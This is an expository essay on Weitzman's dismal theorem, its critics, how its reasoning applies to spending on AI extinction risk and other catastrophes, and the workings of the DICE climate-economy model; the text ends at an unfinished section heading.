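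If η = 2 and n + k = 20, and we ignore the constants, the product e^(2|y|)/|y|^20 falls until |y| reaches 10 and then rises. At |y| = 10, consumption is 1/22,000 of its present level. The infinite part of the sum comes entirely from futures poorer than that, in which nobody could be alive.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman deals with this by setting a lowest survivable level of consumption, D, and giving death a utility of zero. To choose D, he uses a parameter λ that resembles the value of a statistical life, which is the sum people will pay to remove a small risk of death divided by that risk. Someone who needs 0.1% more consumption to accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of death has a λ of 100.

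The link between λ and D follows from the terms of that bargain. A person who accepts a small probability q of death loses q × U(1) in expected utility, where U(1) is the utility of being alive at present consumption. The compensation, λq, is worth λq in utility, because marginal utility is 1 when consumption is 1. The two are equal if λ = U(1), which is [D^(−(η−1)) − 1]/(η − 1). Solving for D gives

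D(λ) = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

With η = 2 and λ = 100, D is 1/101, or about 0.01. Consumption can no longer fall below D in the calculation, so marginal utility cannot exceed D^(−η) and the infinity disappears. In its final form, the theorem is that, for any fixed n and k, the sum worth giving up grows without limit as λ does.

The last column of the table shows how much λ affects the share of consumption worth paying to remove a 0.5% chance of death for everyone. For η = 2, this share is λq/(1 + λq). Weitzman gives the figure for λ = 1,000, and the others follow from the same formula.

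| λ | Lowest survivable consumption | Highest marginal utility | Worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 33% of consumption |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 million | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100 million | 98% |

Studies of how people trade money against danger suggest a λ of about 100 for an individual life. λ is presumably much higher for a whole civilization, but nobody has measured it, and Weitzman thinks it could be estimated to within a factor of ten at best. In the table, a tenfold increase in λ can raise the payment from a third of everything to more than four-fifths.

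How much λ matters also depends on how much is known. Raising λ from 100 to 1,000 makes marginal utility at the floor about 100 times higher, but it also lowers the floor, which makes consumption less likely to reach it. Suppose the power-law tail already applies at these levels. If n + k is 5, the probability of reaching the floor falls to about a fifth, so the contribution of such outcomes to the total grows about twentyfold. If n + k is 20, the probability falls by a factor of about 2,100 and the contribution shrinks about twentyfold, though it would start growing again once λ passed roughly 13,000. A large enough λ will therefore dominate the analysis however much evidence there is, but at any given λ, enough evidence makes the floor irrelevant. The theorem does not show which of these describes climate change.

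In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, a reply to critics, Weitzman (2011) called infinity a "side show" and argued that the real trouble is that the answer depends on details nobody can defend. Weitzman's example put the American value of a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. On a fat-tailed estimate, greenhouse gases equivalent to 800 parts per million of carbon dioxide would give about a 1 in 20 chance of at least 10 °C of warming. If that much warming killed everyone, avoiding the risk would be worth about ten years of income per person. Weitzman admits that the example has many serious flaws. One is that people's behaviour towards tiny risks is a poor guide to what they would pay to avoid a 1 in 20 risk.

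### Would pay anything for a little, but not for a lot

An infinite price for a very small amount of future consumption does not mean that society should spend everything it has. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, showed that where Weitzman's calculation applies, the best amount to spend on protection is still finite. The first unit sent to a destitute future is enormously valuable, but later units are worth less because the earlier ones have already made the future less poor.

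Suppose, for example, that future consumption will be zero with probability 1% and otherwise the same as today, with η = 2 and no discounting. If nothing is saved, the expected marginal utility of saving is infinite. Yet the best amount to save, found by setting the marginal utility given up today equal to the expected marginal utility gained, is only about 13% of today's consumption. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected marginal utility at zero saving is still infinite, but the best amount is about 3%.

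Karp (2009), in *Sacrifice, Discounting and Climate Policy*, went further and called the claim that catastrophic risk overwhelms discounting "unfounded". The example supports this, since halving the probability of ruin from 1% to 0.5% lowers the best amount to save from 13% to 11%, while halving the weight on future utility lowers it to 8%.

Millner accepts the mathematics but objects that it assumes people can transfer consumption to the future with certainty. People have no way to store consumption for the survivors of a climate catastrophe. They can cut emissions, which makes a catastrophe less probable but doesn't rule it out. Carbon dioxide also stays in the air for a long time. Weitzman cites estimates that if it peaked at 800 parts per million and all emissions then stopped, it would still be at about 650 a century later and 500 after a thousand years.

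### Adding a policy

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, raised the related objection that the theorem contains no policies. It values future consumption but does not compare courses of action, and a terrible tail need not affect such a comparison. For instance, if nothing could stop the largest asteroids, the damage they might do would be no reason to choose one asteroid policy over another.

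Nordhaus uses a building code for an earthquake zone to show when the tail would dominate a policy. Planning for the worst earthquake in a century might mean keeping buildings 100 metres from the fault. If that distance hardly changes as the planners consider rarer earthquakes, they can ignore the tail. If it rises for a while and then levels off, the tail matters but there is still a best distance. Under the dismal theorem, the distance would rise to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never level off.

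Millner addressed this challenge with a model in which society spends a share a of its present consumption on cutting emissions, with uncertain results. The model assumes that for very large warming T, the probability density falls as T^(−g(a)) and consumption falls as T^(−γ). Here g(a) is a tail exponent that may rise with spending, and γ comes from the damage function, the formula that converts warming into lost output. The exponent g(a) is unrelated to the climate feedback g and is one more than the exponent α used earlier for the chance of exceeding a given value.

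Utility then becomes negative at a rate proportional to T^(γ(η−1)). Multiplying by the density gives T^(γ(η−1) − g(a)), which has to be added up over all warming however extreme. A sum of T^(−p) out to infinity is finite only if p is greater than 1, so welfare is finite only if

g(a) > 1 + γ(η − 1).

If the condition holds at every level of spending, ordinary cost-benefit analysis works. If it holds only when spending exceeds some level, society should spend at least that much. If it never holds, no amount of spending short of everything passes the test, and the theorem applies to whole policies as well as to tiny transfers.

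Millner applies the condition to the tail from Roe and Baker's feedback formula, for which g is 2 when carbon dioxide stabilises at twice its preindustrial level. With γ = 2, the value in Nordhaus's climate-economy model, the condition is 2 > 1 + 2(η − 1), so η must be below 1.5. With γ = 6.7, which Millner takes from later work by Weitzman, η must be below about 1.15. Weitzman's preferred η of 2 is too high in both cases. At that value, the condition would hold only if g were above 3 for γ = 2, or above 7.7 for γ = 6.7.

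It is not clear that any realistic policy could raise g that far. In Roe and Baker's formula, lower concentrations reduce warming but leave the exponent at 2. Welfare would therefore be infinitely bad under every policy, unless emissions cuts returned concentrations to their preindustrial level. An analyst would then have no basis for preferring strong action to weak action.

Millner's condition also does not depend on how much probability the tail contains. Later evidence made very high sensitivities much less probable, but the exponent in Roe and Baker's formula is still 2. The condition therefore gives the same result before and after that evidence, even though any government would care about the improvement.

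### Is the tail really that fat?

Much of the criticism concerns the probability distribution. Nordhaus doubts that scientists learn about the climate in the way the theorem assumes. Most of what they know about climate sensitivity comes from physical principles, rather than from drawing samples and estimating their spread, and those principles might rule out very high values.

Nordhaus tried to find an upper limit on climate sensitivity in a 400,000-year ice record from Vostok in Antarctica, which shows temperature and carbon dioxide rising and falling together. Part of that relationship exists because warming releases carbon dioxide, so a simple regression of temperature on carbon dioxide overstates the sensitivity and can serve as an upper bound. The regression gave about 10.8 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide after an adjustment for the stronger warming near the poles, and Nordhaus suggested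 cutting off the distribution at around 12 °C.

A second physical argument is about time. Climate sensitivity describes warming after the planet has fully adjusted, and adjustment takes roughly four times as long when sensitivity is twice as high. Millner illustrates this with a simple model of the warming t years after a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide:

T(t) = S × [1 − e^(−K√t/S)],

where K is a constant. However large S becomes, T(t) never exceeds K√t. An unlimited tail in sensitivity is therefore compatible with a firm limit on warming in any given century.

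Millner grants that arguments like these may remove the fat tail in temperature, but denies that they remove the one in consumption. The critics who relied on them used damage functions that leave some consumption at every temperature, even if the average reached the boiling point of blood. Consumption more plausibly reaches zero at some finite temperature. Since K√t keeps growing, warming would eventually have some chance of passing that temperature. If η is 1 or more, any chance of zero consumption makes expected utility infinitely negative. Weitzman had also anticipated the objection, arguing that even if physics set a maximum temperature, nobody could put a reliable upper limit on the damage at that temperature.

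The choice of prior is also disputed. The form s^(−k) comes from the idea that someone who knows nothing about a scale should hold the same beliefs whatever units it is measured in. Millner sees no good reason to apply this idea to the growth of consumption, and points out that maximum entropy, another rule for representing ignorance, gives a prior that falls exponentially. Millner concludes that the resulting tail would be thin. It would be thinner than a power law, but in the normal case the average sum worth giving up would still be infinite, because for a known s that sum is proportional to e^(η²s²/2), which grows faster than the exponential prior falls.

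Nordhaus also looked at actual economic disasters. If the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its former level shrinks in proportion to c^b, expected marginal utility is finite when η is less than b. This tail is much thinner than Weitzman's, which applies to the logarithm of consumption and is too fat for expected marginal utility to be finite at any positive η. Using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, Nordhaus found that output per head had dropped by at least 15% in 11% of ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. Estimates of b for these disasters were mostly around 4.

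Nordhaus concluded that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would need an η of at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show. He seems to have confused two exponents. The estimates describe the cumulative probability, so the theorem would need an η of at least 3. This is still above 2, but the evidence is weaker for the worst disasters. For declines of more than 70%, the estimate of b was 2.36 with a standard error of 0.75, so an exponent below 2 would not be surprising. The true error is also larger than reported because the periods overlap, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A country whose economy collapses can still trade with others and receive aid, but the whole world could not.

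Weitzman showed how much depends on the choice of tail by fitting a power law and a normal distribution to the same two facts about climate sensitivity, a median of 3 °C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The chance of exceeding 10 °C was 1.4% under the power law and 7 in 10 million under the normal. Giving the two equal weight yields about 0.7%, so including the thin-tailed estimate can at most halve the fat-tailed one. Weitzman compares this to getting advice about fire insurance from two equally credible people, one of whom recommends full cover. It would be odd to choose between them by tossing a coin, because ignoring that recommendation could mean losing the house.

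This is a good argument for caution, but it supports a particular finite number rather than an unlimited one. The range of estimates for climate sensitivity has since narrowed, which has made that number smaller.

### Is zero consumption infinitely bad?

The utility function is the weakest part of the theorem. Nordhaus gives the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. With constant relative risk aversion and η above 1, zero consumption is infinitely bad, so society should pay a large part of world income whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

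The mathematical problem is much older than climate economics. As Millner recounts, Karl Menger showed in 1934 that if utility has no limits, there are always gambles that expected utility cannot rank sensibly. Robert Pindyck showed in 2011 that if marginal utility has a maximum, a fat-tailed risk can be preferable to a thin-tailed one, depending on where the maximum is. Weitzman's two distributions show how this could happen. At 800 parts per million, the fat-tailed one gives a higher chance of more than 10 °C of warming (4.8% against 0.6%) but a lower chance of more than 5 °C (38% against 42%). If 10 °C is not very much worse than 5 °C, the thin-tailed distribution is the worse prospect.

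Millner suggests replacing the utility function with a smooth alternative, ζ(ν + c/η)^(1−η), where ζ is a constant that fixes the sign and scale. When ν is zero, this is the usual function. When ν is positive, utility and marginal utility stay finite even at zero consumption. In a test with η = 4 and an extremely fat-tailed distribution, the amount worth giving up for a sure unit of future consumption fell by a factor of about 100 million as ν rose from 0.001 to 1. Raising ν above 1 made little further difference.

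Millner finds only the utility objection robust. The objections about transfers, policies and tails each identify a version of the model in which the theorem fails, but a small, plausible change restores the theorem. That change can be an uncertain transfer, a tail that policy cannot thin enough, or a temperature at which consumption reaches zero. All of these changes require utility to fall without limit. If utility has a lower limit, expected utility is finite under every distribution. Millner also cites a theorem by Graciela Chichilnisky, which implies that with bounded utility, changing sufficiently improbable outcomes cannot reverse a preference for one policy over another.

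But what counts as "sufficiently small" depends on where the limit is. If catastrophe is a million times as bad as the difference between two policies in normal times, a probability of one in a million is enough to matter. Weitzman's floor is also a limit on utility, and the table above shows how much depends on where it is set. Setting ν at 1 is open to dispute too. In Millner's example, it lowers relative risk aversion at present consumption from 4 to 0.8, and makes an extra unit worth only about 2.4 times as much to someone with nothing as to someone at today's average. Few people who thought about a famine would accept that figure. The utility objection therefore removes the infinity, but we still have to decide how bad a catastrophe would be.

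Millner does not think this decision is easy. People differ in how much they fear ruin, and adding up their utilities can bring the infinity back even if each person's utility is bounded. In one example, utility is −(v + c)^(−φ), where c is consumption relative to today's level, φ is a person's aversion to risk and v is a small positive constant. If the share of people falls exponentially as φ rises, with a scale of 1, and v is 0.1, total welfare becomes infinitely negative whenever consumption drops below 27% of today's level. The infinity comes from an ever smaller fraction of ever more cautious people, and it is artificial because no real population contains people of unlimited caution. Still, the example weakens Nordhaus's inference from small asteroid-defence budgets that society cares little about ruin.

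The theorem also leaves out population size. Near-zero consumption would leave few people alive, yet Weitzman's calculation in effect uses the average utility of whoever remains. Millner prefers to multiply the population by the amount by which average utility exceeds a "critical level", the point at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. If population falls as c^θ when consumption c approaches zero, welfare stays finite as long as θ is greater than η − 1. With η = 2, population would only have to fall faster than in proportion to consumption, which seems likely in a famine. The worst outcomes then count for less in the sum, and the question becomes how to value the people who would be missing rather than how miserable the last survivors would be.

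### A disagreement about method

Nordhaus and Weitzman largely agree about the facts but disagree about what an economist should do with them. Dethier argues in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that both consider a civilization-ending climate catastrophe very unlikely, and that both admit they can't say how unlikely. In a 2008 book, Nordhaus took the lack of a reliable probability as a reason to leave such outcomes out of the calculation, while Weitzman took it as a reason to include them.

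Dethier compares this to a debate in epistemology about people who have evidence for a belief but also reason to distrust their own judgment, for example because they have taken a drug that impairs their arithmetic. Some philosophers think the doubt should change the belief, and others think a person can keep the two separate. Weitzman resembles the first group because he builds doubt about the distribution into the distribution itself, while Nordhaus resembles the second.

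But the economists are advising on public policy, so practical reasons also count. Nordhaus argued that a single modeller cannot cover every uncertainty, that committees with varied expertise can do this better, and that governments can revise their policies as they learn. Weitzman appealed to precaution. Climate measurements would not settle this disagreement. Neither would checking whether existing economic models have fat tails, as David Anthoff and Richard Tol did in 2022, because Weitzman objected to the assumptions behind those models.

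Dethier is persuasive about the central dispute but perhaps understates how much evidence can matter. Weitzman's case relied heavily on a 5% chance of extreme climate sensitivity, and estimates of that chance have since fallen. If the remaining chance were one in a billion, the two methods would probably recommend much the same policies, at least for any λ that people would accept. Dethier himself says that if the methods led to the same policies, that would be a good reason to use Nordhaus's simpler one, and he calls for models that compare their recommendations.

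Such a comparison would have to treat all catastrophes alike. An economist who counts climate disasters of unknown probability but leaves out other such disasters will make climate policy look better than it would under either method applied consistently. The value of removing a 1% risk of collapse also depends on whether something else is likely to destroy civilization first. Dethier's examples of other threats include nuclear war and a rogue AI. He suggests that Weitzman's reasoning may call for a much thicker tail for AI than for climate change, because AI catastrophe is far more speculative.

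## Whether the dismal theorem applies to AI

The idea of a thicker tail for AI makes sense for harms that vary in size, but human extinction either happens or does not. If it has probability p and causes a loss L, the expected loss is p × L. This is finite as long as L is, so the infinite expected loss in the dismal theorem does not arise.

In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh adds up the discounted utility of all future years, multiplying each year's utility by a survival term that is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. An ordinary disaster lowers consumption for a while, whereas extinction sets every later term to zero. Leigh notes that the economist Charles Jones's estimates of how much to spend on reducing AI risk support a similar conclusion to the dismal theorem's but do not rely on the theorem.

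Only the theorem's warning about sensitivity still applies. With η = 2, Weitzman's formula for the share of consumption worth paying to remove a risk p of universal death is λp/(1 + λp). If λ is 100, the share is 9% for the skeptics' p of 0.001 and 96% for the concerned group's 0.25. If λ is 1,000, the shares are 50% and 99.6%. These shares are all finite, but a government could hardly use a range from a tenth of consumption to nearly all of it. Data do little to narrow the range, because nobody has observed an AI catastrophe and studies of λ concern small risks to individuals. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, acknowledges huge uncertainty about such parameters but argues that a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem.

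Some AI catastrophes would leave survivors. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) counts as existential risks those futures in which people live on but are irreversibly stuck in a drastically worse state. Survivors could be poor to any degree that still keeps them alive, so Weitzman's premises about consumption fit these futures down to subsistence. Because people die below that level, consumption again has a floor and the loss is finite.

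### What would count as an observation

Weitzman also assumes that the analyst knows the shape of the distribution and needs to estimate only its scale, with the help of n observations. This is a strong assumption to make about AI.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with climate change, where scientists have defined quantities to measure, such as temperature and sea level, and have models that predict them. It argues that for AI, analysts cannot even list the relevant events. The paper illustrates this with a standard insurance model, in which the total loss depends on how many events occur and how large each one is. To use the model, an insurer needs a distribution of the losses an event would cause if it occurred, and so needs some idea of what could go wrong. The paper divides catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined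 but not seen, and those that have happened. Only the last group provides observations in the ordinary sense.

The observations must also come from the same distribution, but AI systems change quickly. If incidents more than two years old are uninformative about current systems, a record that grows by 50 incidents a year will never contain more than 100 useful ones. Weitzman remarks that learning about tails is much harder when the process itself evolves.

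So the proof does not carry over to AI, because it assumes an analyst who knows everything except one parameter. This is not reassuring, since the theorem was meant to show how much ignorance about the tail can matter, and we know less about AI than the proof assumes.

### When the loss has no limit

The expected loss can become infinite again if L does. Suppose every future year of human existence has the same value. At a discount rate of 2%, the whole future is worth 50 times as much as one year. At 0.1% it is worth 1,000 times as much, and at zero its value has no limit unless humanity eventually ends. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh objects to applying ordinary discount rates to lives, since a rate of 5% makes one life today worth more than 8 billion lives in five hundred years. Leigh cites an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for each of the roughly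 100 billion who have lived so far.

Whether these people belong in L is a moral question. On what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the total view, extinction destroys the value of all the worthwhile lives that would have followed. On a strict person-affecting view, nobody is harmed by never being born, so extinction harms only people who already exist, and L is finite at any discount rate.

Other dangers also limit L. Suppose humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century, and each century it survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Removing the risk for this century alone raises it to v + v(1 − r)/r, a gain of exactly v. The gain is the same whether r is 1% or 50%, because a higher r raises the chance of extinction this century but also shortens the expected future.

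Reducing risk therefore has astronomical value only if the reduction lasts. A summary of David Thorstad's paper *High Risk, Low Reward* explains that permanently ending all threats to humanity would be worth more than anything else we could do, however small the threats were. But it is very unlikely that anything people do today could keep the risk extremely low for millions of years.

For extinction, the closest analogue of the dismal theorem comes from uncertainty about how long humanity would otherwise last. If the chance of surviving more than T years fell in proportion to 1/T, the average survival time would be infinite. The fat tail would then be in the value that extinction destroys, even if the probability of extinction were known exactly. Physical limits, such as the lifetime of the Sun, might cut off this tail, but only after billions of years.

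Outcomes worse than extinction could also remove the limit. Weitzman gives death a utility of zero and ranks nothing below it. If an AI catastrophe kept people or other sentient beings alive in great suffering, the harm would grow with their number and with how long they suffered. The average harm would be infinite if the chance of harm greater than x fell only as 1/x. Counting animals can also make it unclear whether part of L is a loss. Leigh reports O'Brien's argument that most wild animals may experience more suffering than wellbeing, in which case human survival might matter to them mainly because future people could help them.

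### Small probabilities of vast stakes

If L is infinite, cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 1% has no higher expected value than cutting it to 9.999%.

A very large finite L leads to a similar problem. Suppose 10^29 lives are at stake, a billion billion for each of the 100 billion people who have lived. Lowering the risk by one part in 10^20 would then save a billion lives on average, which would outweigh nearly anything a government could achieve with certainty. But nobody can tell whether a programme lowers the risk by that much or raises it by the same amount. People do not seem to base their decisions on such calculations either. Bailey estimates in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* that actual spending on the asteroid threat is perhaps $4 million a year.

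These are good objections to arguments that need an astronomical L. They are weaker against concern about AI in general, because even the skeptics' probability of 0.001 is not tiny. With 8 billion people alive, it amounts to 8 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

However, the value of a policy depends on how much it changes p. If a research programme reduced the risk by one in a billion, it would save eight living people on average, and a case for spending billions of dollars on it would again have to rely on benefits in the distant future. Analysts probably know even less about the effects of particular programmes than they do about p, so the argument can still depend on tiny probabilities even if the overall risk is substantial.

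### The upside has a tail too

Some economists think AI might make people a thousand times richer, which nobody expects of global warming. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) treats AI as a trade-off between faster growth and existential risk. Growiec and Prettner suggest that once machines can do all work, output could grow nearly as fast as computing hardware, a rate they put at 20–30% a year. At 25% a year, output would increase about 7,500-fold in forty years.

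How much risk this would justify depends on η. Set present consumption at 1 and measure utility in units that make a little extra consumption today worth its own amount. Raising consumption from 1 to C then adds

G = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η).

If η is 2, this equals 1 − 1/C. A tenfold increase in consumption adds 0.9, and all further increases together add less than 0.1. For any η above 1, G stays below 1/(η − 1). If η is 1, G is ln C, which has no upper limit, and if η is below 1, G grows even faster.

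Now suppose AI kills everyone with probability p and otherwise raises consumption to C. If being alive at today's consumption is worth v, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − p)(v + G) is greater than v, or

p < G/(v + G).

The extra consumption would last for life, so v should be measured in lifetimes of consumption. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give a range of 3 to 10 for the value of a statistical life in these units and use 6 themselves. With v = 6, the highest acceptable risks are:

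| η | Consumption rises 10-fold | 1,000-fold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 1 | 28% | 54% | approaches 100% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 91% | approaches 100% |

If η is above 1, wealth can compensate only for risks below the ceiling, but if η is 1 or lower, enough wealth can justify almost any risk short of certain death. Few people would accept the second conclusion, which is some reason to doubt that such a low η describes how they value enormous wealth.

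Growiec and Prettner reach a similar result with a fuller model. They find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if the risk could not be eliminated. This conclusion changes only if utility has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a very large amount for safety.

The ceiling applies only to consumption. If AI also doubled everyone's remaining years of life, at the same quality, the gamble would be worth taking for any p below 50%, whatever the value of η, because (1 − p) × 2 would be greater than 1. Medical benefits are therefore a better argument than wealth for accepting some risk.

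In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about the spread fattens both tails of the distribution of log consumption. If η is below 1, the upper tail makes expected utility positively infinite. But the price of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is still infinite because it depends on the lower tail, so a society using this model would pay any price for a little insurance even though it considered its prospects infinitely good.

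### What a delay would cost

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses a common argument that the concrete benefits of AI outweigh its speculative dangers, and quotes McGinnis, who thinks regulation would obstruct progress that brings "extraordinary benefits". But the most extraordinary benefits are speculative too, and a delay would postpone most people's access to them rather than prevent it. People who die waiting would miss them, as would everyone if another catastrophe came first.

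Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why faster technological progress might make a catastrophe less likely overall. Humanity would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and a richer society would be willing to give up more for safety. Their result concerns faster progress in all sectors, so it does not show that speeding up AI alone would be safe. They also make an exception for sufficiently extreme policy failures.

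If other dangers carried a 0.1% annual risk of extinction and advanced AI would end them, delaying AI by ten years would add about one percentage point of risk. The delay would improve humanity's chances of survival only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that. Both figures are uncertain, and the assumption that AI would end the other dangers is perhaps the most doubtful.

### Every other catastrophe

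If the dismal theorem justified unlimited spending on AI, it would justify the same for pandemics and nuclear war, but a society that spent everything on one risk would have nothing left for the others. Weitzman raised this problem near the end of the 2009 paper. He thought there were perhaps half a dozen "nightmare scenarios" comparable to climate change at its worst, and listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself), pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems".

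Weitzman answered that each might deserve its own analysis and its own estimate of the extreme tail probability, and that other dangers were no reason to ignore climate change. He admitted that he might have little more than intuition for ranking climate change as the most serious, but supported the ranking with two comparisons. Genetically modified crops seemed less dangerous because natural selection had already tried countless genetic combinations, which provides prior knowledge (a high k). Asteroids seemed less dangerous because astronomers have data on their orbits and past collisions (a high n). A collision of a size that occurs once in a hundred million years has about a 2 in a million chance of happening within two centuries. Weitzman's 1% for a climate cataclysm is 5,000 times as high, although he put the ratio at roughly 10,000.

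Weitzman did not discuss runaway computer systems any further, but they do badly on both of these tests. Evolution has not tested advanced AI, and there is no long record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. Weitzman also relied on published studies that together gave extreme warming a probability of a few percent. The expert panel's median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 are similar, at 1% or 5% depending on the pace of progress. But these forecasts are judgments, whereas the climate studies were at least attempts to estimate a physical quantity from evidence.

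### Why benefits don't add up

Martin and Pindyck worked out how a society facing several catastrophes should choose which to prevent. In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them, and η is 2. Preventing one is worth 33% of consumption if it is the only threat and 40% if the other is also coming, because people who will be poorer value what they have left more highly. Preventing both is worth 60%, less than the sum of the two 40% values, because paying to prevent the first makes people poorer, which makes a second payment more painful.

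If preventing each of the two catastrophes costs 35% of consumption, each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own. But society should prevent only one, because welfare is −5 if it prevents neither, −4.62 if it prevents one and −4.73 if it prevents both.

Their general rule uses a benefit B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and a cost K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1 for each project, where w is the share of consumption people would pay and τ is the share the project costs. The best set of projects is the one that makes

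(1 + the sum of the B's) / (the product of the (1 + K)'s)

as large as possible. Once society has chosen some projects, another is worth adding only if its B/K is greater than 1 plus the sum of their B's. Ranking the dangers and starting with the worst can give the wrong answer. In one example with three catastrophes, the first is the best one to prevent if society can prevent only one, but preventing the other two and accepting the first is better still. The complication disappears if η is 1, when each project can be judged separately.

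Martin and Pindyck apply the rule to rough figures for seven catastrophes: a mega-virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With η = 2, society should prevent all of them except climate change and earthquakes. With η = 4, it should prevent climate change but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

AI is not among the seven dangers, but the figures for them can be used to estimate how valuable an AI project would have to be to be worth adding. With η = 2, the benefits of the five chosen projects add up to 0.45, so another project needs a B/K above 1.45. An AI safety programme that permanently cost 1% of consumption would therefore have to be worth more than about 1.4% of consumption. With η = 4, the required B/K is 4.8, and the same programme would have to be worth about 4.5%. These estimates are rough because adding AI to the list of dangers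 would also change the benefits of the other projects.

A substantial risk of extinction could easily clear these hurdles. But the model cannot treat extinction as a very large drop in consumption, because Martin and Pindyck have to assume that the tails are thin enough to keep welfare finite. They model deaths separately, treating the death of a given share of the population as at least as bad as the loss of five times that share of consumption. Extinction also differs from a loss of consumption in how other threats affect the value of preventing it. The threat of a poorer future makes it more valuable to prevent a further loss of consumption, while a second threat of extinction makes it less valuable to prevent the first.

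### Policies with tails of their own

In *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology*, the economist Bryan Caplan repeats a challenge from Ronald Bailey, who asks why nobody has applied the dismal theorem to the chance that bad government policy will wreck civilization. Caplan expects climate activists to dismiss the challenge as a debating trick, but he sees no way to avoid it.

The challenge also applies to AI. Strict controls might push development towards less careful groups, or give one government enough power over AI to make its rule permanent. If any possibility of unlimited loss justified unlimited precaution, it would justify unlimited precaution against strict controls as well as against AI.

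The best reply is to accept the symmetry and compare the two risks. Weitzman asked how to weigh the bad tail of climate change against those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering, and he wanted research into the side effects of geoengineering before anyone needed it. With a finite L, a rule that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1% is worth having if it adds only a 0.1% risk of an equally bad political catastrophe, but harmful if it adds a 2% risk.

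One kind of mistake may also be easier to correct than the other. Leigh points out in the Australian Treasury lecture that governments can repeal a bad policy, whereas Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible. This difference favours rules that expire unless legislators renew them and counts against any measure that would be hard to undo.

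## Integrated assessment models of climate change and their critics

The dismal theorem compares today with a single future date. To set a carbon tax, a government needs more detail, such as how much harm another tonne of carbon dioxide does and how quickly emissions should fall. Economists usually estimate these with an integrated assessment model, which combines a model of a physical or technical system with a model of the economy to compare policies. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which Nordhaus has revised repeatedly since about 1990.

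### How DICE works

DICE treats the world as one economy that produces one good, and moves forward in steps of five years. In the 2023 version, which Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) describe in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, world output in each period is

Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7.

Here K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour and A is productivity. Ω is the share of output that climate damage destroys, and Λ is the share spent on cutting emissions.

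In 2020, each $1,000 of output released about 0.29 tonnes of carbon dioxide from industry. In the model, this figure initially falls by 1.5% a year without any policy. A policy then removes a share μ of the emissions.

The oceans and land absorb part of what remains, though a smaller part as emissions accumulate. The rest raises the concentration in the air, and warming follows from the logarithmic formula with a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, after a delay while the oceans heat up. Damage is proportional to the square of warming:

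Ω = 0.003467 × T².

Cutting a fraction μ of emissions costs a share Λ = θ × μ^2.6 of output, where θ is the cost of eliminating emissions entirely. That cost falls from 11% of output in 2020 to 2.7% by 2100. Halving emissions in 2020 would have cost only 1.8% of output, so the last cuts are far more expensive than the first.

People consume or invest whatever output is left. DICE converts consumption per person into utility with the same formula as Weitzman's theorem, multiplies by population, discounts the future and adds up all the periods. A computer then searches for the path of investment and emissions cuts that maximizes this total. In the utility formula, Barrage and Nordhaus use η to compare richer and poorer generations, not to represent aversion to risk.

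The model projects 3.6 °C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6 °C on the best path. Compared with current policies, the best path is worth about $120 trillion, or 1.8% of the present value of all consumption, and limiting warming to 2 °C is worth $107 trillion.

### The price of one more tonne

The social cost of carbon is the present value of the harm caused by emitting one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. For a tonne emitted in 2020, DICE estimates it at $66 under current policies and $50 under the optimal policy, which reduces warming and therefore the harm from an extra tonne.

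A rough calculation shows where such figures come from. If the world has warmed by 2 °C and produces $130 trillion a year, the damage formula implies that each further degree costs about 2 × 0.003467 × 2, or 1.4% of output, which is $1.8 trillion a year. The IPCC's best estimate is that a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by 0.45 trillionths of a degree, so each tonne does about 81 cents of damage a year. If this damage grows by 2.2% a year along with the economy, its present value at a discount rate r is $0.81/(r − 0.022).

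| Discount rate | Rough formula | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $29 | $32 |
| 4% | $45 | $49 |
| 3% | $101 | $87 |
| 2% | no limit | $176 |
| 1% | no limit | $485 |

DICE's figures stay finite at low rates because growth slows in the model. They still rise fifteenfold between the top and bottom of the table, even though the scientific assumptions stay the same.

### The damage function

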